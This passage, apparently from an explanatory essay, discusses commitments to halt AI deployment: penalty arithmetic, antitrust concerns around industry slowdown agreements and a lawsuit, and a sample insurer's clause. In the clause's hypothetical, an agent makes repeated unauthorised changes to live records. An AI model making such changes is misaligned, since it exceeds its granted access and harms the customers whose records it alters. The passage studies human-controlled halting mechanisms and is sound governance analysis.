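With g = 1, it must be 83% sure. At g = 2 or more, however sure it is, halting would be worthwhile only if there were a penalty for carrying on. Karnofsky thinks some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so they would need a penalty too.

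Agreements of this kind can create legal trouble because competition law restricts deals in which competitors limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

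The suit's claims are only allegations, and similar public statements by several leaders are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the suit may make lawyers cautious about proposals such as OpenAI's shared limits on perplexity. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could state, for example, that developers may share evidence about a danger and agree on how to test for it, as long as they don't discuss prices or customers. If a government required every developer to halt under the same conditions, developers wouldn't need an agreement.

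### The insurer's clause

The insurer can do most of this alone. It already has a trigger and restart terms, but nothing yet stops it from weakening them between halts. It chooses a 60-day notice period because its current halt can last at most six weeks before it must retire the agent.

The insurer also sets a penalty for breaking the promise. It could save up to £150,000 in overtime by running the agent during a halt. The penalty must exceed £300,000 to outweigh that saving if outsiders would discover only half of such breaches. The insurer deposits £350,000 with a law firm so that it can't later refuse to pay.

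> The agent loses access to live records after the fifth unauthorised change in a week, and regains it only on our published restart terms. This applies whatever the overtime costs and whatever other insurers do. We may tighten these terms at any time. To loosen them, the head of data protection must publish the new wording, the evidence for it and the best argument against it, and our outside auditor must agree. Looser terms take effect 60 days later and never apply to a halt that has already begun. The only exception is a plain mistake, such as a misprinted number, which the auditor may correct at once. If we keep the agent running when these terms require a halt, we will tell every affected customer within a week, and our law firm will give the £350,000 it holds to a consumer charity.
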